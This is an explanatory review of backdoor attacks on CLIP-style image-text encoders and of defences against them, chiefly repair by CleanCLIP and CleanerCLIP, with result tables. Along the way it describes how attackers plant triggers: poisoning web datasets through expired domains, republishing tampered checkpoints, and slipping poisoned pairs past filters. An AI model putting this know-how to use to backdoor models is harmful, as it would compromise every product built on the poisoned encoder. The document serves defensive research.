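# Defending CLIP-family encoders against backdoors by re-alignment, label-free detection and test-time prompting

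## How a backdoor gets into a CLIP encoder and how a defence is judged

A CLIP-family encoder is a pair of neural networks, one that turns images into vectors called embeddings and one that does the same for text. Training gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, so a program can compare an image directly with a piece of text. A backdoor is a learned link between a mark (the trigger) and a label (the target label), both chosen by the attacker. A backdoored encoder gives any picture with the trigger an embedding close to the target label's, whatever else the picture shows, and embeds other pictures normally. Researchers have proposed defences that repair the encoder, check it for a backdoor, or examine each picture as it arrives.

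CLIP-family encoders are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Many other systems reuse these encoders. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) list image search, captioning and question answering among the uses, and note that chat models such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder to process images. One backdoored encoder can therefore end up in many products whose builders never saw its training data.

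### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each encoder ends in a vector scaled to length one, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is simply their inner product. Training runs through the data in batches of N pairs (32,768 in the original). A batch allows N × N combinations of image and caption, of which only N are real. The contrastive loss measures how badly the encoders tell the real ones from the rest:

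$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

I_j is the embedding of the j-th image, T_j is the embedding of its caption, and the angle brackets denote cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For each image, the loss exponentiates the similarity to every caption in the batch and computes the share of the total that belongs to the image's own caption. It does the same for each caption across all images, then averages the negative logarithms of these shares. The loss is close to zero when every real pair has nearly the whole share, and it grows as the shares of mismatched pairs increase. Training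 needs no manual labels because the only supervision is the text that accompanied each image online.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, the main variant, which replaces this loss with one that scores each image-text pair independently of the rest of the batch. SigLIP's embeddings serve the same purposes.

### Zero-shot classification, with and without a trigger

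Zero-shot classification needs no further training. The user writes one caption per class, the text encoder embeds the captions, and CLIP assigns each image the class whose caption is most similar to it. Used this way, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the 1,000-class ImageNet test without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

Suppose a user has three classes. The similarities below are invented.

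| Image | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a cat" | "a photo of a banana" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.14 | dog |
| The same dog with the trigger | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.34 | banana |

Neither the captions nor the rule for choosing among them has changed. Only the image's embedding has moved.

Training installs the link because it lowers the loss, as a calculation with the same numbers shows. Suppose a poisoned pair matches the triggered dog picture with the banana caption, the encoder at first ignores the trigger, and the batch contains only the three captions. At a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the banana caption takes about 8% of the image's total, so the image's term in the loss is −ln 0.08, or roughly 2.5. Once the trigger moves the embedding to the position in the second row, the share rises to about 93% and the term drops to 0.08. Other poisoned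 pairs show other animals, streets or rooms, so only the trigger reliably appears with the banana caption.

Measurements on real encoders fit this account. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found that two images carrying the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78 in a poisoned model, while two natural images typically had 0.1. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, found that the embeddings of an image and its triggered copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in a clean model and about 0.2 in a poisoned one. A poisoned model therefore places a triggered image far from its clean version and close to unrelated triggered images. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, describe these backdoors as changes to the geometry of the embedding space, whereas a backdoor in an ordinary classifier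 shifts a boundary between classes.

### Poisoned web data and republished checkpoints

Carlini and Terzis first demonstrated backdoors in models that learn from images and text together. They altered 300 of the roughly three million pairs in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a web dataset that most later studies also use. The trigger was a patch covering less than 1% of the image. Zero-shot classifiers built on the poisoned encoders assigned about half of the triggered images to the target label, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on clean images. When they kept 300 poisoned pairs but shrank the dataset to 50,000, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. The number of poisoned pairs appears to matter more than their share of the dataset, so a bigger dataset offers little protection by itself, although these tests stopped at three million pairs.

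That experiment assumed that an attacker can get pairs into the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this is realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many web datasets are lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images for themselves. If the domain behind an address expires, its next owner controls what later users download. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million pairs. For CC3M, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08% of the images, and the researchers counted at least 29 downloads of the dataset a month.

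Someone who owns a domain can change the images it serves but not the captions in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues showed that poisoning still works under this limit, but their test made the model misread chosen images and did not plant a trigger. It is a modest inference that a full backdoor would also work, since Bansal and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 84% on CC3M with 1,500 altered images and unchanged captions. To look for real attacks, Carlini and colleagues searched CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found no malicious case. Their remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, so that a changed image fails the check. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted it.

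The other route is to publish a backdoored model instead of a poisoned dataset. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) warned that people download trained models from sources they cannot vouch for. The backdoor in its classifier for American street signs partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) extended the idea to general-purpose encoders, with a third party altering a clean encoder and republishing it. The paper demonstrated this on OpenAI's CLIP without access to its training data. On STL10, a ten-class test, zero-shot accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%, while 99.96% of triggered images received the target label.

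Bansal and colleagues did something similar by fine-tuning the public CLIP checkpoint on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%, while attack success rose from 0% to 94.6%, so a customer who tests the download on ordinary pictures would notice nothing wrong. Republishing a checkpoint also gives an attacker more freedom than slipping pictures into a crawl, because the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, note that compromised encoders may also come from outsourced training or closed commercial interfaces.

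### The standard triggers

Most of the experiments use four attacks that researchers first devised for ordinary image classifiers:

- BadNet: a small patch with a fixed pattern covers part of the picture. It goes back to Gu and colleagues.
- Blended: a faint pattern runs through the whole picture, as in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017).
- WaNet: a slight, smooth warping bends the picture in a way that people seldom notice. *WaNet* (2021) introduced it.
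- Label-consistent: the poisoned examples keep labels that fit them. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, proposed this because mislabelled examples stand out when a person looks through the data. In the CLIP version, the patch appears only on pictures whose captions already mention the target.

BadNet and the label-consistent attack use patch triggers, which occupy a small area, while Blended and WaNet use pervasive triggers, which change the whole image slightly. A defence that looks for one suspicious region suits patches but is less effective against pervasive triggers. The label-consistent attack can also get past an earlier check, because a filter that looks for captions that don't match their images will pass its examples.

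### Why defences for classifiers do not carry over

Backdoor defences for classifiers existed well before CLIP, and most rely on the classifier's fixed list of labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for a small change to the input that would make the classifier assign that label to images. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the scanner reports a backdoor. A CLIP-family encoder has no fixed list of labels. Its user writes the classes at the time of use and can change them each time, and the attacker's target could be any phrase. Zero-shot classification also has no trained classifier to scan.

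A defender could train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that. Jia and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built from backdoored encoders, each with the attacker's target among its classes. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its anomaly index exceeds 2, and it missed all three, which scored 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), who built the label-free scanner DECREE, had one success with scanning a classifier, but only where its labels included the attacker's target.

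Another kind of scanner is a model trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones, so the defender must first train many of both. Feng and colleagues point out how much computing this takes. MNTD, the best-known method of this kind, needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, and creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes about 48 hours. Training the backdoored encoders one after another would therefore take about eleven years.

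Singh and colleagues sort repair methods for classifiers into three groups, each with its own obstacle. Some need samples of the poisoned data, which a defender seldom has. Others add new parameters, which changes the embeddings other systems depend on. The rest need large amounts of clean training data. Repair methods also commonly distort images, which can make a caption false. For example, a horizontal flip doesn't change whether a picture shows a dog, but it does change whether the dog is to the left of a car, as its caption might say.

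### What a defender has to work with

The options for dealing with a suspect encoder depend mostly on access. A company that hosts its own copy has the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights or the input. A customer of a closed service can only send images or sentences and receive embeddings. In either case, the defender may or may not have trustworthy image-caption pairs or know in advance which classes matter.

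| Point of intervention | What the defender usually needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model | Weights, clean image-caption pairs, computing time for fine-tuning | A changed encoder |
| Scan the model | Weights and gradients, some images or texts | A verdict on the encoder |
| Check the input | Embeddings from an interface, often with a class list or auxiliary models | A score for each image, or a cleaned image |

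Repair is the only one of the three that removes the link itself, but it is also the most demanding. Singh and colleagues assume 250,000 clean pairs, 1/1600 of what OpenAI used to train CLIP, and estimate that repair takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer resources than training from scratch. They also report success with synthetic pairs for defenders who have no real ones. Defenders usually have to assume that real pairs are clean. Bansal and colleagues say explicitly that they assumed the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 was free of poison.

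A scan happens once, before anyone uses the encoder, and if the scan flags it, the owner decides what to do. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a scan that needs the model's weights and reconstructs a likely trigger. The defender can then repair the model by fine-tuning it, with a small labelled clean set, to ignore that trigger.

Checking inputs requires the least from the encoder's owner but adds computation for every image. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024), which introduces BDetCLIP, assumes the defender receives image and text embeddings but knows nothing about the architecture or the attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method needs no weights, gradients, classifier scores or clean data. It masks parts of the image and measures how far the embedding moves. A method that needs little access to the encoder can still have other requirements. *DEFUSE*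 (2026) reconstructs an image from its embedding and uses a second encoder, which the defender has to trust, to check whether the original and the reconstruction have the same meaning.

### The measures, and why they do not line up

Studies of repair report a pair of numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free test images that get the right label. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that get the target label:

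$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered images from non-target classes that receive the target label}}{\text{all triggered images from non-target classes}}
$$

Neither measure means much alone, since an encoder that output only noise would have a very low ASR. Studies of scanning report detection accuracy, the share of encoders that the scanner classifies correctly as clean or backdoored. This figure depends on the ratio of clean to backdoored encoders in the test set. When Jia and colleagues ran MNTD on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers, its average accuracy was 0.5, no better than guessing. On a collection with nine backdoored models for every clean one, a scanner that labelled every model backdoored would score 0.9.

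The usual measure for checks on single images is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random triggered image a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for refusing an image, which makes it convenient for research but an incomplete measure of how a detector performs in practice. For example, if one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that stops 95% of triggered images and wrongly stops 1% of clean ones will refuse about a hundred clean images for each triggered image it receives.

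These measures describe different things and cannot be converted into one another. Even a detector with perfect accuracy does not change the ASR of the encoders it flags. An input check with a given AUROC reduces ASR by an amount that depends on the chosen threshold, and the encoder's own CA does not reflect the rejection of clean images at that threshold.

Figures for the same measure can be just as hard to compare. Jia and colleagues count every triggered image when they compute ASR, including those that already belong to the target class, and report a clean model's rate as a baseline. This baseline is 10% on STL10, which has ten classes, and close to zero on ImageNet, which has a thousand. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits that CLIP classifies poorly without further training, a clean model already assigns 54% of triggered images to the target, so the backdoor accounts for only part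 of a 100% ASR. CA varies just as much with the starting model. An encoder trained on CC3M alone reaches about 19% on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP about 60%, so a two-point drop is a larger relative loss for the first.

How well a defence works can depend on the trigger. Singh and colleagues tested RoCLIP, an earlier defence that relies on heavily distorting the training images. It cut the ASR of a Blended trigger from 99.4% to 1.5% but left that of a BadNet patch at 75.1%, and it lowered CA by about ten points in both cases. Poisoning rates also differ between studies. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poison 10% of their training images and test on ten-class datasets, whereas the 1,500 poisoned pairs common in CC3M experiments are 0.05% of the data.

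Attacks with similar settings can have very different ASRs. With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, a patch of the same size and a ResNet-50 image encoder, Carlini and Terzis measured an ASR of about 50%, while Bansal and colleagues measured 98%. The two groups used different patch patterns, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data, and neither study isolates which of these caused the gap. A defence that lowers the ASR to 10% therefore achieves a larger reduction in the second setting than in the first.

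## CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on clean pairs and re-aligns each modality

CleanCLIP repairs a backdoored encoder by training it further on clean image-caption pairs. Bansal and colleagues presented it in 2023, when they knew of no earlier defence for models that learn from images and text together, and it is now a common baseline for later repair methods. The original results are mostly of historical interest because they cover four triggers borrowed from classifier research, and newer triggers, such as the structured ones of Singh and colleagues, can survive the repair. The experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of clean data from that of the training objective.

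### One loss across modalities and one within each

A backdoor in CLIP creates a link across modalities, between a mark in an image (the trigger) and a phrase in a caption. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that this link would weaken if the encoders also had to learn from images alone and from text alone. Comparing two images doesn't involve captions, so associating the trigger with the word "banana" doesn't help the image encoder with that task.

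CleanCLIP therefore adds a self-supervised loss, one that needs no captions or labels to define the right answer. For each image in a batch, a program makes an altered copy, for example by rotating the picture or changing its colours. For each caption, it makes a copy with a few words replaced, moved or deleted. The new loss has the same form as the contrastive loss but matches each item with its own copy:

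$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

The tilde marks the embedding of an altered copy. The loss falls when each image's embedding is closer to that of its own copy than to those of the other images' copies, and likewise for captions. CleanCLIP minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary contrastive loss, L, and this new one:

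$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{repair}} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}
$$

Both weights are 1 in the main experiments. The ordinary loss keeps images aligned with their captions, which zero-shot classification depends on.

The clean pairs contain no triggers, so neither loss penalises the backdoor directly. One plausible explanation for why it still fades is that the self-supervised loss is new to the encoder and changes its weights more than the ordinary loss does. The encoder has already trained on similar pairs with the ordinary loss, so further training with it changes the weights very little. Nothing in the clean data depends on the response to the trigger, so training does not preserve that response as the weights change. Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and later experiments cast doubt on part of it.

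### Results for four triggers

Bansal and colleagues trained encoders from scratch on CC3M, with a ResNet-50 for images and a transformer for text. Each attack poisoned 1,500 pairs, with "banana" as the target label. They then fine-tuned the poisoned models for 10 epochs on 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M, or 3.3% of the training data. The original training had run for 64 epochs on the full dataset.

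They also ran the repair with each loss on its own. Each cell below gives clean accuracy on ImageNet, then ASR, in percent.

| Trigger | No fine-tuning | Ordinary loss only | Self-supervised loss only | Both (CleanCLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.06 / 99.94 | 18.49 / 99.8 | 13.05 / 0.9 | 18.10 / 10.46 |
| Blended | 18.33 / 99.45 | 17.83 / 99.0 | 11.09 / 0.5 | 18.14 / 9.8 |
| WaNet | 18.83 / 99.17 | 17.87 / 98.0 | 12.79 / 0.02 | 18.69 / 0.1 |
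| Label-consistent | 19.33 / 83.58 | 18.43 / 70.12 | 13.43 / 0.9 | 18.99 / 11.08 |

CleanCLIP cut the ASR of the BadNet trigger from 99.94% to 10.46% and lowered accuracy by about one point. It nearly eliminated the WaNet backdoor, but for the other three triggers, roughly one triggered image in ten still received the label "banana".

The columns for the separate losses support the reasoning behind the method. Fine-tuning on the same clean pairs with the ordinary loss alone left almost all of the backdoor in place, so clean data was not enough by itself. The self-supervised loss alone brought ASR below 1% for every trigger, but the encoders lost between 30% and 40% of their accuracy because nothing kept the images aligned with the captions.

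That drop in accuracy also complicates the argument. The backdoor is itself an alignment between certain images and a caption, so a procedure that damages alignment in general will damage the backdoor too. Part of the very low ASR under the self-supervised loss alone may come from this general damage. Adding the ordinary loss back restores accuracy but also some of the backdoor, with ASR rising from 0.9% to 10.46% for BadNet. CleanCLIP is a compromise between preserving accuracy and removing the backdoor, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

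Bansal and colleagues tested the Blended trigger with λ₁ held at 1 and λ₂ raised from 0.5 to 8. ASR fell at each step while accuracy stayed about the same, so the equal weights used in the main experiments were not the best for that trigger.

### What happens to the embeddings

The repair should also move a triggered image's embedding back towards that of its clean version. To check this, Bansal and colleagues added the Blended trigger to 500 ImageNet pictures and measured how far it moved each embedding. Their distance is d = 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine similarity of the clean and triggered embeddings. Bansal and Singhi's slides about the work add a figure for fine-tuning with the ordinary loss alone.

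| Encoder | Distance d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned with the ordinary loss | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Poisoned, then repaired with CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The similarity is below 1 even in a clean encoder, because the Blended pattern changes the whole image. CleanCLIP closes about 86% of the gap between the poisoned encoder and the clean one, compared with about 3% for the ordinary loss.

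Another measurement supports the view that the backdoor links an image to text. In the poisoned encoder, triggered images matched the banana caption but lay far from real photographs of bananas, at a distance of 1.5 (similarity 0.25). After the repair, this distance fell to 0.5. That is a similarity of 0.75, about the same as the similarity between a triggered image and its own clean version. It is therefore hard to tell how far each triggered image has returned to its own content, since the repaired encoder may simply place many pictures closer together. ASR doesn't measure this recovery, because an image that no longer gets the label "banana" may still get another wrong label.

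### Attempts to stop the backdoor during training

Self-supervision did not prevent most backdoors from forming when Bansal and colleagues used both losses from the start on the poisoned data. The resulting encoders had an ASR of 90.7% for BadNet, 99.2% for Blended and 88.4% for WaNet. Only the label-consistent attack failed, with an ASR of 0.01%. While poisoned pairs remain in the data, the ordinary loss continues to reinforce the link between trigger and caption, and the self-supervised loss does not outweigh it.

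The CleanCLIP paper also adapts Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method for classifiers that looks for poisoned examples and trains the model to unlearn them. The adapted version used OpenAI's clean CLIP to score how similar the image and caption were in every CC3M pair, and treated the 10,000 lowest-scoring pairs as suspect. These included 65% of the BadNet examples and 54% of the Blended ones, but only three of the 1,500 label-consistent examples, whose captions match their images. The final attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9% for BadNet and 99.4% for Blended. More than 500 poisoned pairs had escaped detection in each case, and 75 are enough for an ASR of 95% on CC3M.

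Learning speed was another possible way to identify poisoned pairs. The similarity between image and caption rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones, so the encoder learned the backdoor early in training. But the best time to look for unusually similar pairs varied between runs. In a run with 1,000 Blended examples among 1.5 million pairs, the 5,000 most similar pairs at one point included only 368 poisoned ones. Unlearning the suspected pairs left the ASR at 98.5%.

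These failures help explain why CleanCLIP repairs a finished encoder. A filter has to catch nearly every poisoned pair among millions, while a repair needs a much smaller set of trusted pairs.

### Repairing OpenAI's CLIP

Few people would use encoders trained on CC3M in a product because they are too inaccurate, so Bansal and colleagues also repaired their poisoned copy of OpenAI's CLIP, this time with 250,000 clean pairs. ASR fell from 94.6% to 17%, and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

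The repair was less complete than on the small encoders, even though it used two and a half times as much clean data. About one triggered image in six still received the attacker's label, which is too many for any use where an attacker can try several pictures. The two experiments also differ in learning rate and in how the backdoor got into the encoder, so the size of the original training set may not explain the weaker repair.

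### How much clean data, and from where

The amount of clean data matters far more for some triggers than for others. The table gives the ASR after repair, in percent, for encoders trained on CC3M.

| Clean pairs | BadNet | Label-consistent | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.0 | 27.5 | 5.9 | 0.16 |
| 50,000 | 50.3 | 20.3 | 1.7 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 0.1 |

Ten thousand pairs were enough to remove most of the effect of the two pervasive triggers, but the patch triggers of BadNet and the label-consistent attack needed more. The patch was harder for the encoder to unlearn than a slight warping, even though a person can easily see a patch and may miss the warping. A defender who tests a repair only on pervasive triggers could badly underestimate how much data it requires.

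Small differences in these figures mean little. For Blended, the ASR after repair with 100,000 pairs is 7.2% here but 9.8% in the main comparison, although the set-up appears to be the same. Fifty thousand pairs also gave a better result than 100,000. The drop for BadNet between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs is too large to dismiss, but three dataset sizes are too few to establish a general threshold.

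The clean pairs can come from outside the original dataset. Bansal and colleagues repeated the repair with 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with captions written for research, and with 100,000 from SBU Captions, which pairs online photographs with their owners' descriptions. The average ASR across the four attacks fell from 95.5% to 9.8% with MSCOCO and 6.9% with SBU Captions, but results varied widely by attack. MSCOCO left BadNet at 29.3% and removed Blended entirely, while SBU Captions left BadNet at 2.5% and Blended at 19.7%.

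Accuracy fell more with these datasets, from an average of 18.9% to about 15.1%, a loss of one fifth. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the new pairs differ too much from the training data. But they also used a self-supervision weight of 8 and a learning rate 50 times higher than in the main experiment, and either change could have contributed.

The ASR that remains after repair also rises with the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the training data. With a self-supervision weight of 8, the repair left a BadNet ASR of 2.4% in an encoder trained with 75 poisoned pairs, 3.7% with 300 and 7.7% with 1,500. When the same 1,500 pairs were part of a dataset of only 500,000, the repair left 24.7%, and raising the self-supervision weight to 8 reduced this to 14%. All these encoders had an ASR of at least 95% before repair, so the initial ASR gives little indication of how hard a backdoor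 will be to remove.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

A defender who needs only one classifier with a fixed list of classes can use the simpler method of fine-tuning the poisoned image encoder on clean, labelled images. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 per class. ASR fell to zero for BadNet, Blended and WaNet and to 0.17% for the label-consistent attack. The similarity between an image and its triggered copy rose from 0.19 to about 0.65, a smaller increase than with CleanCLIP.

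Changing the encoder's own weights matters. When Bansal and colleagues froze the poisoned encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings with clean ImageNet data, the BadNet trigger still had an ASR of 89.8%. The same kind of classifier on an encoder repaired with CleanCLIP had an ASR of 3.7%, with accuracy unchanged at 40%. A company that adds its own classifier to a poisoned downloaded encoder therefore inherits the backdoor unless someone repairs the encoder first.

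Supervised fine-tuning needs labels, and it harms the encoder when there are few of them. Fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled images also reduced ASR to zero, but accuracy was only 12.7%, below the poisoned encoder's 19% with no labelled images. Accuracy rose to 21.9% with 10,000 images and to about 41% with 50,000. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder forgets much of its earlier training even when fine-tuned on little data, which would explain why the backdoor disappears at every dataset size.

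Training on labels also does nothing to keep image embeddings aligned with the text encoder, so it produces a classifier for the chosen classes. It cannot replace CleanCLIP when other systems rely on the encoder for search, captioning or labels that users write themselves. The 41% and the earlier 19% are not directly comparable, because only the fine-tuned model learned from ImageNet labels.

### When self-supervision was part of the original training

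The encoders that Bansal and colleagues repaired had all learned their backdoors through the ordinary loss alone. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when training also includes self-supervision while the backdoor forms. This case is realistic because methods such as SLIP add self-supervision to CLIP's training to raise its zero-shot accuracy. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

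Verma and colleagues compared two training objectives. One was the ordinary contrastive loss, and the other added the self-supervised loss for images and text, the combination CleanCLIP uses for repair. They trained encoders with each objective on CC3M, with 1,500 poisoned pairs, and on CC6M, six million pairs taken from a larger dataset, with 3,000. The BadNet trigger reached an ASR above 99% in all four combinations of objective and dataset. For a fair comparison, they selected encoder versions with similar starting accuracy.

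They then applied CleanCLIP to each poisoned encoder with 100,000 clean pairs for 20 passes, trying between a dozen and about seventy learning rates per encoder. After every pass they measured accuracy and ASR. They counted an encoder as clean if its ASR was at most 5%, and reported the most accurate clean one. This favours CleanCLIP, since a real defender doesn't know the trigger and can't use ASR to choose the best version.

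The table shows how much accuracy changed, relative to the poisoned encoder, when ASR was reduced to 5% or less. The image encoder is a ResNet-50 unless otherwise noted.

| Poisoned encoder | Ordinary loss only | Ordinary and self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, BadNet | 3% gain (16.00% to 16.49%) | 17% loss (17.04% to 14.16%) |
| CC6M, BadNet | 1% gain (23.76% to 24.04%) | 45% loss (23.86% to 13.05%) |
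| CC6M, label-consistent | 10% gain | 16% loss |
| CC6M, BadNet, vision transformer | 30% loss | 41% loss |
| OpenAI's CLIP, BadNet added by fine-tuning | 17% loss | 33% loss |

The repair reduced accuracy more in every case where the poisoned training had included self-supervision. Two of the rows also show a large drop with the ordinary training loss alone. For OpenAI's CLIP, a 17% drop means accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50%. Bansal and colleagues had kept 57%, but they used more clean data and accepted an ASR of 17%. The drop in accuracy can therefore look small or large depending on how much of the backdoor the defender is willing to leave.

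It can also be hard to decide when to stop the repair. For encoders trained with the ordinary loss on CC6M, the repair moved steadily towards high accuracy and low ASR, so a defender could run it for as long as resources allowed and keep the final version. For encoders trained with the combined objective, the best version appeared partway through. Further training could both lower accuracy and raise ASR, but a defender without the trigger could measure only accuracy.

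Verma and colleagues also put five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for repair, a tenth of the share in the original training data. Encoders trained with the ordinary loss kept their accuracy but ended with an ASR of 30% to 50%. With the combined objective, the CC6M encoder reached an ASR of 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, and the CC3M encoder's ASR never fell below 90%. CleanCLIP therefore depends heavily on almost perfectly clean data, and Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report that CC3M contains an accidental backdoor.

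#### Why these backdoors are harder to remove

One possible reason is that the repair uses a loss the encoder has already learned to minimise, in which case a different loss should help. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding deep clustering, which sorts the clean images into 1,000 groups and trains the encoder to predict each image's group. In one version, they used a strong SigLIP model to assign the groups, to test the approach under favourable conditions. The backdoor still survived unless accuracy fell sharply.

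Verma and colleagues conclude that the combined objective plants the backdoor more strongly. "More strongly" must mean that the backdoor is harder to remove, because ASR before repair was slightly lower with the combined objective. Their conclusion therefore restates the finding without explaining the mechanism. One possible explanation is that an altered copy of a triggered image usually still contains the trigger, so the self-supervised loss would encourage the encoder to represent the trigger as a stable part of the image during poisoned training. They did not test this.

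The comparison also varied batch size, with 256 pairs for training with the ordinary loss and 128 for training with both losses. Batch size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Bansal and colleagues used batches of 128 with the ordinary loss and could repair their encoders. The two studies also got different results for the label-consistent attack under the combined objective. Its ASR was 0.01% in the earlier study, on CC3M, and 88% in the later one, on CC6M with twice as many poisoned pairs. Neither study explains the difference.

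Several other remedies failed on the CC6M encoder trained with both losses:

- Strong penalties on large weights did not remove the backdoor at any of nine strengths.
- Shrinking the weights and adding random noise before the repair did not help enough either.
- Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss to as much as 8 produced no clear improvement, although it had helped with encoders trained on the ordinary loss.
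- Extending the repair from 20 passes to as many as 100 reduced the loss of accuracy from 45% to 24%, which was the most useful change but still a high price.
- Doubling the clean data to 200,000 pairs led to a loss of about 90%.

The last figure is surprising, since the same encoder lost only 45% with half the data. The search with 200,000 pairs covered 14 learning rates, compared with 23 in the main experiment, and may have missed better settings. The figure shows how sensitive the results are to tuning, and is weak evidence that more clean data does harm.

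Verma and colleagues advise people who train on web data to use only the ordinary loss and accept slightly lower accuracy to get an encoder they can clean later. This advice suits organisations that do their own training, but it offers less protection to someone who downloads an encoder. In the experiment with OpenAI's CLIP, the original training used only the ordinary loss, and the researchers introduced self-supervision when they added the backdoor. An attacker who republishes a checkpoint could do the same, whatever objective the original developer used.

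### CleanerCLIP changes the captions

*CleanerCLIP* keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third that works on the text. Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing or moving a few words changes a caption's meaning too little to disturb a well-made backdoor. Their method generates two short versions of a caption. One keeps the main subject, action and object, and the other changes the adjectives, the action or the nouns. For instance, "A brown dog chases a red ball" might become "dog chases ball" and "dog carries ball". The added loss pulls the image towards the accurate version and away from the false one. This adds little computation because each pass uses only about 1,000 captions in this way, out of 500,000 clean pairs.

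Xun and colleagues compared the methods on copies of OpenAI's CLIP that they had poisoned by fine-tuning. The figures are ASR in percent. SIG and SSBA are two more triggers from work on classifiers.

| Trigger | No repair | Ordinary loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 91.28 | 62.14 | 1.88 | 0.45 |
| Blended | 68.70 | 40.45 | 13.29 | 12.84 |
| SIG | 80.08 | 7.71 | 10.06 | 1.41 |
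| WaNet | 91.83 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| SSBA | 50.08 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 1.06 |

Among the five triggers in the table, the changed captions helped most against SIG and hardly at all against Blended. They made a larger difference against BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, where ASR was 69.87% after CleanCLIP and 17.85% after CleanerCLIP with 3,000 changed captions per pass. On the same five triggers, both methods reduced accuracy from about 59% to between 52% and 55%, with little additional loss from CleanerCLIP.

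The ordinary loss gave very different results from those of 2023. It almost removed the WaNet backdoor, whereas it had left 98% in the experiments on CC3M. Xun and colleagues planted their backdoors in only five passes of fine-tuning and used five times as much clean data for the repair, and either difference could explain the result. This means that the need for self-supervision depends partly on how the backdoor got into the encoder. All the triggers in this comparison were in images, and Xun and colleagues say they do not know how well CleanerCLIP works against attacks on the text side.

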